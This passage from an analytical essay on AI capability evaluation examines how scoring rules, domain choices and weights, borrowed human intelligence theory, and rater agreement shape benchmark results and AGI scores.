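| Arithmetic margin | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Success if the weakest ability decides | 27% | 27% |
| Success if the margins average out | 73% | 50% |
| Success with no reading demand | 27% | 73% |

If the weakest ability determines the score, the two models get the same score, but A fails because of arithmetic and B because of reading. Filing the item under "arithmetic" would lead B's developer to work on an ability B already has. If the score depends on the average margin instead, A does better than B on an "arithmetic" item despite being worse at arithmetic.

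The bottom row shows why evaluators try to isolate abilities. Without the reading demand, only the arithmetic margin is left, so the item measures arithmetic, and both rules give A a score of 27% and B a score of 73%.

Under the averaging rule, adding a reading demand to a pure arithmetic problem raises A's chance of success from 27% to 73%, because A's surplus in reading now counts. This seems wrong, since having to read a problem should not make it easier. Letting one ability compensate for another makes more sense when an item can be answered in either of two ways, such as by remembering a fact or deriving it.

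Prunty and colleagues use a "soft minimum", which has both rules as extremes:

m = −(1/τ) × ln[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

m₁ to m_K are the margins on the K abilities that the item requires, and m is the combined margin entered into the logistic function. (The full model also adds a constant, which is zero in this example.) The exponentials give extra weight to low margins, and τ controls how much. As τ approaches 0, m approaches the average margin, and as τ grows, m approaches the lowest margin. With τ = 1, model A's margins of 3 and −1 give e^(−3) = 0.05 and e^1 = 2.72. The average of these two exponentials is 1.38, so m is about −0.33 and A succeeds 42% of the time. The same calculation gives B 39%.

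### Which rule fits AI systems

Real items seem to follow both rules. Arda and colleagues give an example of each, using estimates of which models had mastered which skills. One item, which appears to follow the weakest-link rule, is about people trading books and requires tracking both the order of events and who has which object. Models that had mastered both skills solved it 74% of the time, compared with 33% or 22% for models with only one, depending on which skill, and 10% for models with neither.

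Their compensatory example involves word limits and writing dialogue in Urdu. Models with both skills succeeded 93% of the time, those with only the word-limit skill 97%, those with only the Urdu skill 42%, and those with neither 12%. The researchers conclude that either skill is enough, but this seems to overstate the value of the Urdu skill, since models with only that skill failed more than half the time. An evaluator could reasonably give this item "word limits" as its primary label and lose very little information.

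A study of planning has more data, though its comparison of the rules is flawed. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 planning items to language models from three families. They compared statistical models with one to four underlying abilities, including a non-compensatory version that multiplies the chances of success on each ability, which would give A 26% and B 20% in the word problem. The non-compensatory version with two abilities had the lowest, and therefore best, score on the AIC, a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. It scored 20,978, compared with 21,245 for a single ability and 23,033 for two abilities under a compensatory rule.

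However, their compensatory rule gives a system's two abilities equal weight on every item and adds them together. The sum is a single number, so this is the single-ability model with unnecessary parameters, and it could hardly have performed best. A fairer comparison would let some items depend more on one ability than on the other. The results favour a model in which an item requires both abilities over one with a single planning ability, but they don't rule out one ability compensating for the other.

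Choosing the wrong rule matters most for models with uneven abilities. Suppose the weakest ability determines performance, but an evaluator who already knows that A's arithmetic is 2 assumes that abilities are averaged. To explain A's 27% on the word problem, the evaluator would have to estimate A's reading at 0, when it is actually 4. Other items would correct some of this error, but Tamano and colleagues show mathematically why people who are strong in one skill and weak in another still get estimates that are too low, especially for the stronger skill. They also cite simulations in which the average error is small, particularly when the skills are positively correlated. That may be less reassuring for AI evaluators than for schools, because AI systems often have very uneven abilities.

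Non-compensatory models are nevertheless uncommon, partly because they are harder to fit, as *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) explains. Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after a simulation with 20 artificial agents whose capabilities they knew. Their estimates of language ability correlated with the true values at 0.67 under averaging and at 0.90 under τ = 1. But they used the same rule to generate the answers and to analyse them, so the simulation shows only that τ = 1 makes abilities easier to estimate if tasks follow that rule. The researchers leave whether real tasks follow it to future work.

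### Where isolation fails

Every text item needs language. Prunty and colleagues found some language demand in all 19,535 of their items, although 97% required only level 1 or 2 on a scale that goes up to 5. An evaluator can't remove the reading demand but can keep it low. If the weakest ability determines the result, a reading demand of 1 will rarely affect models with reading 4, since a margin of 3 gives a 95% chance of success, but it will affect model B a lot. So whether a test isolates arithmetic depends on the models as well as the items. A label that is right for the best current models could be wrong for a small model that runs on a phone.

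Tools can change what a test measures even when its questions stay the same. If both models in the example get a calculator that removes the arithmetic demand, A succeeds 95% of the time and B 27%, and the word problem has become a reading test. Web search likewise turns a memory test into a search test. Burnell and colleagues want any human comparison group to have the same tools as the AI system, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures search instead of memory. Software around a model can also substitute for less obvious abilities. Prunty and colleagues mention a background monitor that keeps track of things, which replaces object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight). A primary label should therefore come with a list of the permitted tools.

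Composite domains can't be isolated even in principle. A test that needed only one faculty wouldn't measure problem solving. A composite test can still have a single primary label, but the evaluator needs separate tests of the component abilities to find the cause of a low score. If a model has a margin of 3 on both reading and arithmetic, the weakest-link rule predicts 95% on the word problem. A score of 60% would suggest either that the model has trouble combining reading and arithmetic or that the rule is wrong.

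Isolation can also make a test less like the work people care about. A company that wants a model to handle written invoices needs reading and arithmetic together. On the pure arithmetic test, B beats A by 73% to 27%. On the word problem, B has no advantage if the weakest ability determines the result, and does worse than A if the margins average out. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system on the actual job, but are a way to explain failures there. That seems about right for pure tests in general.

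### Alternatives to a single label

One option is to sort items by subject and ability at the same time. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, do this in a benchmark of Chinese-language questions, on which they evaluated 304 models. A maths question from China's university entrance exam goes under education and reasoning, for example, and a question on medical ethics under medicine and knowledge. The grid has this many items in each cell:

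| Subject area | Knowledge retrieval | Logical reasoning | Instruction following | Open-ended generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and maths | 5,200 | 21,450 | 3,100 | 2,406 |
| Healthcare | 18,300 | 5,100 | 4,800 | 2,048 |
| Finance | 14,200 | 8,400 | 4,100 | 2,063 |
| Law and policy | 15,100 | 6,200 | 3,500 | 887 |
| General language | 4,500 | 3,200 | 18,400 | 7,484 |
| Agents and tools | 2,100 | 15,400 | 8,033 | None |

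(The cells add up to 175,971, although Fang, Li and colleagues give the total as 207,843.)

The grid helps explain why a model fails at, say, medical reasoning. If the model also fails at medical knowledge but does well at legal and financial reasoning, the problem is probably medicine. If it does well at medical knowledge but fails at reasoning in every subject, the problem is probably reasoning. A grid is therefore preferable when users care about particular subjects and the evaluator has enough items to fill the cells.

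Row totals can mislead, though, because the cells differ so much in size. Suppose a model gets 80% of knowledge items and 60% of reasoning items right in every subject. Pooling each row's items would give it 76% in healthcare and 64% in science and maths, even though it is equally good at both subjects. Comparing subjects within a column is safer.

Fang, Li and colleagues argue that their benchmark separates abilities that older ones mix together. They ranked the models under three sets of weights, one favouring language, one professional subjects and one reasoning. A model's rank moved by up to 11.4 places on average, compared with about 5 on older Chinese benchmarks. Distinct abilities would produce large shifts, but so would having many models with similar overall scores. The weights applied to broad areas such as law and mathematics rather than to the columns of the grid, so the shifts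 are little evidence of whether the grid separates reasoning from knowledge.

A grid still assigns each item only one capability, so it doesn't solve the problem of classifying the word problem. A medical ethics question, for example, surely needs some reasoning as well as knowledge.

Another option is to keep the primary label and record the secondary demands alongside it. Each item's score still counts only once, but when a model does badly in arithmetic, the evaluator can compare its scores on items that need little reading with its scores on items that need a lot. Model B would do well on the first group and badly on the second, while Model A would do badly on both. This seems the best default for a battery with about ten domains and a short table of results. It requires only some extra ratings, though raters won't always agree on them. But recording a demand doesn't correct for it, so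 B's arithmetic score will stay too low unless the evaluator reports the reading-heavy items separately.

A full demand profile replaces the primary label with a rating of each item on every ability. The evaluator then estimates all the abilities together from the whole pattern of answers. This approach is better when most items unavoidably need several abilities, or when the aim is to predict success on tasks with new combinations of demands. It works only if the demands vary separately. Prunty and colleagues had to merge 16 capabilities into eight dimensions because difficult items tended to demand many capabilities at once.

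Estimating many separate abilities also takes a lot of items. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models from three benchmarks. When an ability had fewer than ten items, its estimates often tracked accuracy on those items poorly. Only 19 of the 35 had more than ten items in every benchmark.

Even with plenty of data, a full skill profile may add little to sorting each item under one category. Arda and colleagues tested whether their skill estimates for 3,811 models tracked accuracy on new items that needed the same skill. Controlling for each model's overall accuracy, the average correlation was 0.35, but it was still 0.22 when they randomly reassigned the new items' skills within each benchmark. Controlling for accuracy on the benchmarks' own 38 subtasks, it fell to 0.02. On these five benchmarks, filing each item under a single subtask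 captured almost everything the 100-skill profile could add.

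## How the evaluator's choice of domains changes the reported result

An evaluator who has filed every test sensibly still has to decide how many domains to have and how much each should count. These decisions can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose two models take four tests:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 90 | 60 |
| Geometry | 90 | 60 |
| History | 40 | 70 |
| Planning | 50 | 65 |

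If algebra and geometry form a single mathematics domain and all three domains count equally, B scores higher, averaging 65 to A's 60. If algebra and geometry are separate, making four domains, the same answers give A the higher average, 67.5 to B's 63.75.

The extra domain raises the weight on mathematics from a third to a half. If history and planning share the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever mathematics counts for more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the total. Counting all domains equally favours whichever subject the evaluator has divided most finely, even though it sounds neutral.

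The number of questions in each domain can also act as a hidden weight. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that MMLU, a popular test of academic and professional knowledge, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A simple average over all questions therefore counts law almost six times as much as chemistry, though nobody has argued that performance on law questions is six times as informative about intelligence.

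Evidence can help evaluators decide where to draw the boundaries between domains. If algebra and geometry scores rise and fall together across hundreds of models, counting them as separate domains mostly counts the same thing twice. Evidence helps less with choosing how much weight each domain gets, because that also depends on what the reader wants the model for.

### Ten human abilities and an AGI score

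*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, makes each worth up to 10 points, and calls the total an AGI score. A system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI.

| Domain | Examples of what the tests ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
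|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts about science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Answering questions on a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, working out a hidden rule, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, comparing tunes, following a film | 2 | 4 |
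| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing and generating images, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

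The tests are task descriptions with some examples rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a fixed dataset because datasets usually cover an ability incompletely, and a system can do well on a dataset without being able to do the task.

Each domain also has parts with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning gives 4 points to induction, 2 each to deduction and theory of mind, and 1 each to planning and adapting to feedback. Speed has ten parts, so one of them, moving a mouse pointer quickly (for example, to draw circles), counts for about as much of the general intelligence score as planning does.

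These scores cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now old, and the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed no other models in August 2026. The totals have changed only once, to correct an error. The paper first gave GPT-5 58% because its summary listed 5 points for working memory, when the detailed results added up to 4.

### The same results added up differently

Several critics accept the domain scores but object to how Hendrycks and colleagues combine them. The table below shows the totals under some alternatives. The last row comes from a published recalculation, and the others are simple arithmetic on the ten domain scores.

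| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten domains with equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged into one domain | 28% | 61% |
| Speed left out, as in Google DeepMind's list of faculties | 27% | 60% |
| Reynolds's illustrative weights | 30% | 64% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics left out | 13% | 40% |
| Fourati's stricter averaging | 7% | 24% |

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat every ability as equally important, even though a slow system can still learn while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds suggests weights that range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed, based largely on how strongly each ability correlates with general ability in people. Reynolds worries that equal weighting gives too high a score to a system with no long-term memory, yet the suggested weights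 cut memory storage from 10% to 7% and raise GPT-5's score. Lacking an ability altogether can be crippling even if that ability correlates only modestly with general ability in people, nearly all of whom can remember yesterday's events. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and asks developers to report the equal-weight score as well.

Reynolds also notes that CHC theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, which doubles its weight, as splitting mathematics did for models A and B.

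Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one domain should not make up for an absence in another. This is the weakest-link question from the word problem, applied to whole domains. Fourati uses the generalised mean, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores:

M = [(s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

The generalized mean with p = 1 is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give low-scoring domains more influence on the result, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root). Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from the original 58% to 24%.

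A score of zero in any domain would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%, which corresponds to a floor of about a millionth of full marks. A floor of a thousandth would give 31%. The choice of floor changes the result a lot but isn't based on GPT-5's performance, since nobody can measure a model's memory to a millionth. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This seems like weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten domains aren't in the same unit.

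Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia". They recommend reporting all ten domain scores.

The weights also matter less as a system gets close to the top. They make no difference at 100%, which requires full marks in every domain. Even a score above 95% requires more than 5 points out of 10 in every domain, because nine perfect domains add up to only 90. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 in every row of the table, and would do so under any positive weights, because it did at least as well in all ten domains. But the weights do affect claims about how far a system still has to go. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, but with different weights the figure could just as easily have been a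 quarter or nearly two-thirds.

When domains overlap, an ability can count for more than its listed weight. Vision and hearing are worth 20 points together, but working memory gives another 8 to tasks with images, sounds or a mixture, so a perfect text-only system could get at most 72%. The reasoning domain may also partly test vision. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the problems as text descriptions, and conclude that the remaining gap is probably in perception. If so, weak visual perception lowers a model's score in vision, working memory and reasoning.

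### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and the dispute over it

Psychologists built CHC theory by applying factor analysis, the statistical method behind the loadings described earlier, to a century of test scores. The theory has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which items go together. The middle level contains about 16 broad abilities, including reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, usually written *g*.

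Hendrycks and colleagues call the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and say that nearly all major clinical intelligence tests now draw on it. One of those colleagues, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped develop the theory. They also refer readers to its critics, including Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, whose 2019 article covers empirical, clinical and policy challenges to it.

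Part of the disagreement is as old as the theory, which combines work by psychologists who differed about *g*. John Carroll put it at the top of the hierarchy, while John Horn doubted that it existed. Almost everyone accepts that scores on different tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that the dispute is over whether *g* is a real capacity that causes these correlations or only a summary of them. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test might draw on a sample of many small processes, so two tests would correlate because their samples overlap, even if no single ability lay behind both. Another proposal is that abilities strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a child with a good memory learns more words, which make the next thing easier to remember.

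The same doubt applies to the broad abilities, since they come from the same kind of analysis. It barely affects CHC's use as a list of things worth testing, but it weakens the case for weights based on *g*, such as Reynolds's, and for any claim that a domain score measures a single mechanism.

CHC theory has an advantage as a source of domains because nobody designed it to make an AI system pass or fail. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them, and asks evaluators to disclose those choices. The evidence from people doesn't establish that generating images and having a natural-sounding voice should each get 3 points.

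### Jingle, jangle and other faults

The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name. Hendrycks and colleagues include theory of mind and planning in "reasoning", while Burnell and colleagues put theory of mind under social cognition and planning under executive functions. GPT-5 got full marks for both abilities. Without them, its reasoning score would be 4 out of 7, or 57%, instead of 70%. A reader who compared "reasoning" scores from the two taxonomies could mistake this difference for a change in the model.

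The term "general intelligence" has the same problem. Krakauer points out that in psychology it describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. A group of models that were bad at everything could show a strong general factor if the models that did slightly better on one task also did slightly better on the others. An AGI score instead measures how much one system can do.

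The jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names do. Hendrycks and colleagues use "long-term memory storage" to mean the ability to keep learning from new experience, which Khoja and Hiscott also call "continual learning". Burnell and colleagues would put much of it under "learning". A company that saw the same weakness reported under both "long-term memory storage" and "learning" might conclude that the model had two problems and pay for two solutions.

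Evaluators can also choose domains because tests for them already exist. CHC protects against this somewhat, since it includes a domain in which both models scored zero, and an evaluator working from the popular AI benchmarks of 2025 would probably not have chosen that domain. But CHC rests on factor analysis, which can only find abilities that the original tests covered and on which people differ. If every adult can tell that a cup behind a box still exists, that ability produces no correlations and therefore no factor. An AI system may still lack it, and Prunty and colleagues object to job catalogues for much the same reason.

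A third fault is to revise a definition after seeing the results. An evaluator whose favourite model is slow might decide that speed isn't part of intelligence. There are good reasons to leave speed out, but they are more convincing when given before the tests are run. Even careful definitions change a little. The first version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues defined general knowledge by what "most members of society" know, and a later version by what most well-educated people know. The scores stayed the same, so this looks like a harmless clarification, and readers can check because both versions are public.

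### Whether human domains carry over to AI

The argument for borrowing human domains is that people are the only example of general intelligence we have, and that psychologists have spent decades learning to separate human abilities. Testing what adults can do also makes sense if the aim is to compare AI with a well-educated adult.

Sühr and colleagues reply that a psychological test is an instrument calibrated on a particular population. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm might show a number, but the number would not be a pulse. They state the requirement as measurement invariance. Suppose the score on item i is

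Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

This is the earlier measurement equation for a single ability ξ, with loading λᵢ and an added constant, αᵢ, that reflects how easy the item is. The test is invariant if people and AI systems with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores. If the loadings or constants differ between the two groups, equal scores don't mean equal ability.

A person who can repeat a list of 20 digits after hearing it once has an extraordinary working memory. But a language model can copy the digits from its input, so a perfect score is very weak evidence that it can keep track of several pieces of information while solving a problem.

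Sühr and colleagues take their main example from personality tests, which often reverse the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything averages 3. Human averages in one sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would appear to have a normal human personality.

This example is less damaging to ability tests, which have right answers. If a model solves a calculus problem, the solution is correct regardless of the internal process that produced it. Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore defend their scores as a record of which tasks a system can do. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly allows that a score used as a description mostly requires correct sampling and arithmetic, but says that comparisons across model families need separate evidence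 that the items keep their meaning.

But Hendrycks and colleagues say they also investigate whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have", and the objection still applies to that aim. Results from two models can't show whether the ten domains are distinct in AI, and a later attempt to fit CHC domains to the scores of many models failed.

Language models may also have different boundaries between capabilities than people do. People with brain damage can lose language and still do maths or play chess, which is good evidence that language is separate from these abilities in humans. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in September 2026 in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. This is an opinion rather than an experimental result, but it shows why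 evidence for a boundary in people doesn't settle whether models have the same one.

Domains based on human abilities also carry assumptions about what counts as part of a mind. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses search or a very long input to make up for poor memory. The blog post *a bad definition of agi* asks why writing out a chain of reasoning isn't also a contortion, since it uses strong writing to make up for weak logic. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that long inputs take a lot of computation and don't scale to weeks of experience, but this doesn't give a general rule for what counts as a contortion. Burnell and colleagues test a system together with its built-in tools, so they could give a model some credit for memory if it saved notes in a file, while Hendrycks and colleagues could give it none.

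Sühr and colleagues would rather develop tests around the ways AI systems actually differ, but they admit that this is hard at present. Calibration requires a population, and it is unclear what that would be when one leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, and the field changes every few months. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes a middle course of using the methods of psychometrics but not the human tests, partly because developers can study those tests and program the solutions. It also proposes excluding acquired knowledge and testing the ability to learn new skills. GPT-5's score of 40% in the table above comes from following that advice and dropping the three most knowledge-heavy CHC domains.

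The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both papers. Human domains are a reasonable first draft of a taxonomy for AI. An evaluator who uses them should expect to merge, split or drop some once enough models have been scored, and shouldn't cite a century of research on people as evidence that the domains will fit AI unchanged.

### The case for a fixed definition

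An evaluator could also stipulate domains instead of trying to find the true ones. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test", in a passage that *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) quotes as a concession. Boring called this definition narrow but thought any rigorous discussion of the tests had to start from it.

A claim with no stated definition or test can be worse than a result that depends on the evaluator's choice of domains. In September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Nobody can check such a claim, or tell whether someone who denies it disagrees about what the model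 can do or about what "AGI" means.

Khoja, a co-author of the definition, has by contrast made a testable forecast, giving a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Someone who thinks the ten domains are badly chosen can still bet against this forecast. In a later note on the Khoja and Hiscott essay, Khoja reported more confidence in these numbers after seeing newer models.

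Defining the domains by a fixed list makes a score checkable, but it doesn't make each domain a distinct ability, and the list can be wrong for years. The score is also checkable only if the scoring is as fixed as the list. Hendrycks and colleagues fix the domains and the points but let graders choose the tests, and they expect different people to get different estimates. If one grader gives a model 96% in 2028 and another gives it 93%, Khoja's forecast will be hard to settle. Evaluators could avoid most of these problems by naming the exact tests and pass marks for each part in advance, and by publishing the score for every part so that readers can apply their own weights.

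## Whether reviewers and raters can tell the domains apart

Two evaluators can use the same domain definitions and still sort items differently. If one puts a trick riddle under attention and the other puts it under executive functions, a model's score in each domain depends partly on who sorted the items. Evaluators can check for this before testing any models by asking experts whether the definitions are clear and having several raters independently sort the same items.

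### The review of 445 benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how clearly researchers define what their benchmarks measure. It started with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing published up to 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened the titles and abstracts and discarded papers that did not introduce a benchmark or that needed audio or video, which left 522. On a sample of 50 papers that people had also sorted, the model kept eight of the nine that belonged and let in two that didn't. The 29 experts then read the 522 papers, each in their own field, and kept 445. The procedure excludes benchmarks that AI companies release without submitting them to a conference.

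One expert coded each paper with a questionnaire about the ability or application that the benchmark targets, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims. In 78.2% of papers, the authors defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the same term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Across all papers, including those without a definition, 225 had contested targets and 203 had widely agreed ones. So the papers without a definition seem to have dealt mostly with contested abilities, where readers most need one.

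Authors described their target as a composite of several abilities in 61.2% of cases. The ability to act as an agent, for example, might include recognising what the user wants and producing output in the right structure. Reviewers found that authors measured such parts separately in 261 benchmarks and did not in 46, so only about 15% of the benchmarks with parts lumped them together. But this standard is easy to meet, because a benchmark with one score for "intent recognition" and another for "structured output" counts as measuring them separately even if the two scores always rise and fall together across models.

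The standard for evidence of validity was also low. The 53.4% of papers that met it include some whose only evidence was an argument that their tasks came from real work. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of most of the papers can't tell whether a gap between two models is due to chance.

### How far the reviewers agreed, and what kappa corrects for

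Two experts independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Across 30 questions they gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average, but people who answer at random will also agree sometimes. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance. Bean and colleagues use the Brennan-Prediger version, which assumes that a guessing rater picks each possible answer equally often, so chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is 50%. Their average kappa was 0.52, which they call moderate. It was lower on most of the questions that matter for domains:

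| What the reviewers recorded | Result | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Authors define what they measure | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition | 0.32 |
| Target is a composite | 61.2% | 0.38 |
| Parts measured separately | 261 yes, 46 no | 0.42 |
| Authors give evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |
| Authors compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 0.22 |

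The two reviewers agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defined its target at all, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Cohen's kappa, the more common way to correct for chance, would be lower still because it estimates chance agreement from how often the raters actually give each answer. If both reviewers said yes to a random 78.2% of papers, they would agree 65.9% of the time (0.782² + 0.218²), which is more than they did. With so few papers, the shortfall could be due to chance. Still, the 78.2% is best read as a rough figure that depends on who read each paper.

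If two experts with the whole paper in front of them can't agree on whether it defines "reasoning", a third person probably can't use that definition to sort items.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors define the ability precisely enough to act on and state which aspects they leave out. Where no definition is generally accepted, authors can say what the ability excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. They should also test separately for anything else the task requires. If a reasoning test requires facts about the world, the evaluator should first check whether the model knows them and adjust the score accordingly. The same applies to strict output formats, which 21.1% of the benchmarks require. Finally, authors should look through the errors, because if most failures on a reasoning test are formatting slips, the test isn't measuring reasoning.

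One proposal is to rate how much reading comprehension and logical reasoning each GSM8K word problem requires. Such ratings are useful only if different raters give similar ones.

### Two language models rate 18 capabilities

Prunty and colleagues collected ratings of this kind for about 19,500 items from 22 existing benchmarks. They wrote a rubric for each of their 18 capabilities, with levels from 0 (the item doesn't need it) to 5 (only a small minority of people could meet the demand), and gave examples for each level. On the rubric for theory of mind, solving a Sudoku is level 0, and recognising that someone who hits a coconut with a rock is trying to get at the food is level 1. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated every item on every rubric.

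The researchers measured agreement in two ways. A rank correlation shows whether the two models put the items in the same order, even if one is consistently harsher. A weighted kappa also counts differences in the level of the ratings and gives more weight to larger ones. A capability had to reach 0.30 on at least one measure to stay in the study.

Two capabilities failed, with rank correlations of 0.09 for "Attention and Inhibitory Control" and −0.03 for "Prospective Memory", while the other 16 ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The rubrics may be only part of the reason. Prospective memory means remembering to do something planned, which a single written question rarely requires. Attention here means controlling one's thoughts or behaviour to focus on the task, which arguably every question requires. When nearly all items deserve the same rating, tiny differences decide their order, so even careful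 raters can end up with a correlation near zero. But the two models' attention ratings also differed by 0.87 of a level on average, so the models seem to have applied the scale differently too.

Dropping both capabilities was reasonable, since nobody can estimate an ability from ratings that amount to noise. But the abilities may still be important, and AI systems may still have them. When the researchers asked 410 employees to divide 100 points among the capabilities their work requires, these two received about 7 points. An employer who uses the resulting profiles will learn nothing about either capability.

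Prunty and colleagues also report that, for every capability they kept, the two models' ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. This is weak evidence that the models agree, since the two capabilities that failed, attention and prospective memory, had rates of 79% and 82%. On a six-point scale where most ratings are low, two raters can easily be within one level of each other even when their ratings are unrelated.

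Among the survivors, agreement was highest for theory of mind (0.81), followed by emotion perception and spatial reasoning (both 0.72), and lowest for mental simulation (0.38), working memory (0.39) and cognitive flexibility (0.40). The capabilities with high agreement have a recognisable subject matter, such as other people's beliefs or the layout of a room, while those with low agreement are processes that could be involved in a question about anything. About a quarter of the items also came from three benchmarks built to test theory of mind, so part of the 0.81 may only reflect both models' ability to recognise a theory-of-mind test.

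### Merging sixteen capabilities into eight

Raters who agree about each capability separately may still be unable to tell capabilities apart. Difficult items tended to demand many capabilities at once, so a statistical model would have had little basis for deciding which of them caused a failure. The researchers calculated how strongly the ratings of each pair of capabilities correlated across items, then used a clustering procedure to merge those that correlated at roughly 0.5 or more, which left eight dimensions. The table gives the rank correlation between the two raters in brackets after each capability. The last two columns come from a simulation that tested whether the statistical model could recover known abilities.

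| Dimension | Capabilities in it | Items that need it | Recovery if abilities average out | Recovery under the soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control | Working memory (0.39), cognitive flexibility (0.40), metacognition (0.44), perception and pattern recognition (0.43) | 100% | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Language | Language (0.46) | 100% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Semantic memory | Semantic memory (0.47) | 99% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
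| Action planning and simulation | Planning (0.53), procedural memory (0.65), mental simulation (0.38), spatial reasoning and navigation (0.72) | 94% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning (0.67), functional perception (0.41) | 92% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Episodic memory | Episodic memory (0.50) | 50% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind (0.81), emotion perception and empathy (0.72) | 42% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
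| Object permanence | Object permanence (0.54) | 36% | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Prunty and colleagues note that merged capabilities need not be conceptually similar. The merging depends on which items are in the set. If most questions that require planning also involve finding a route, ratings of planning and spatial reasoning will rise together, and adding a few thousand questions about planning a budget might separate them again. The number of dimensions also depends on the chosen cut-off of 0.5, and a stricter one would have left more.

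Readers can easily overlook that the six AI systems' low average of 1.99 for "planning" is a score for a whole group of four capabilities. When the researchers match systems to jobs, they give each capability in a group the group's score, so a system that plans well but navigates described spaces poorly would receive the same middling score for both. A manager who sees that score might wrongly conclude that the system is weak at planning.

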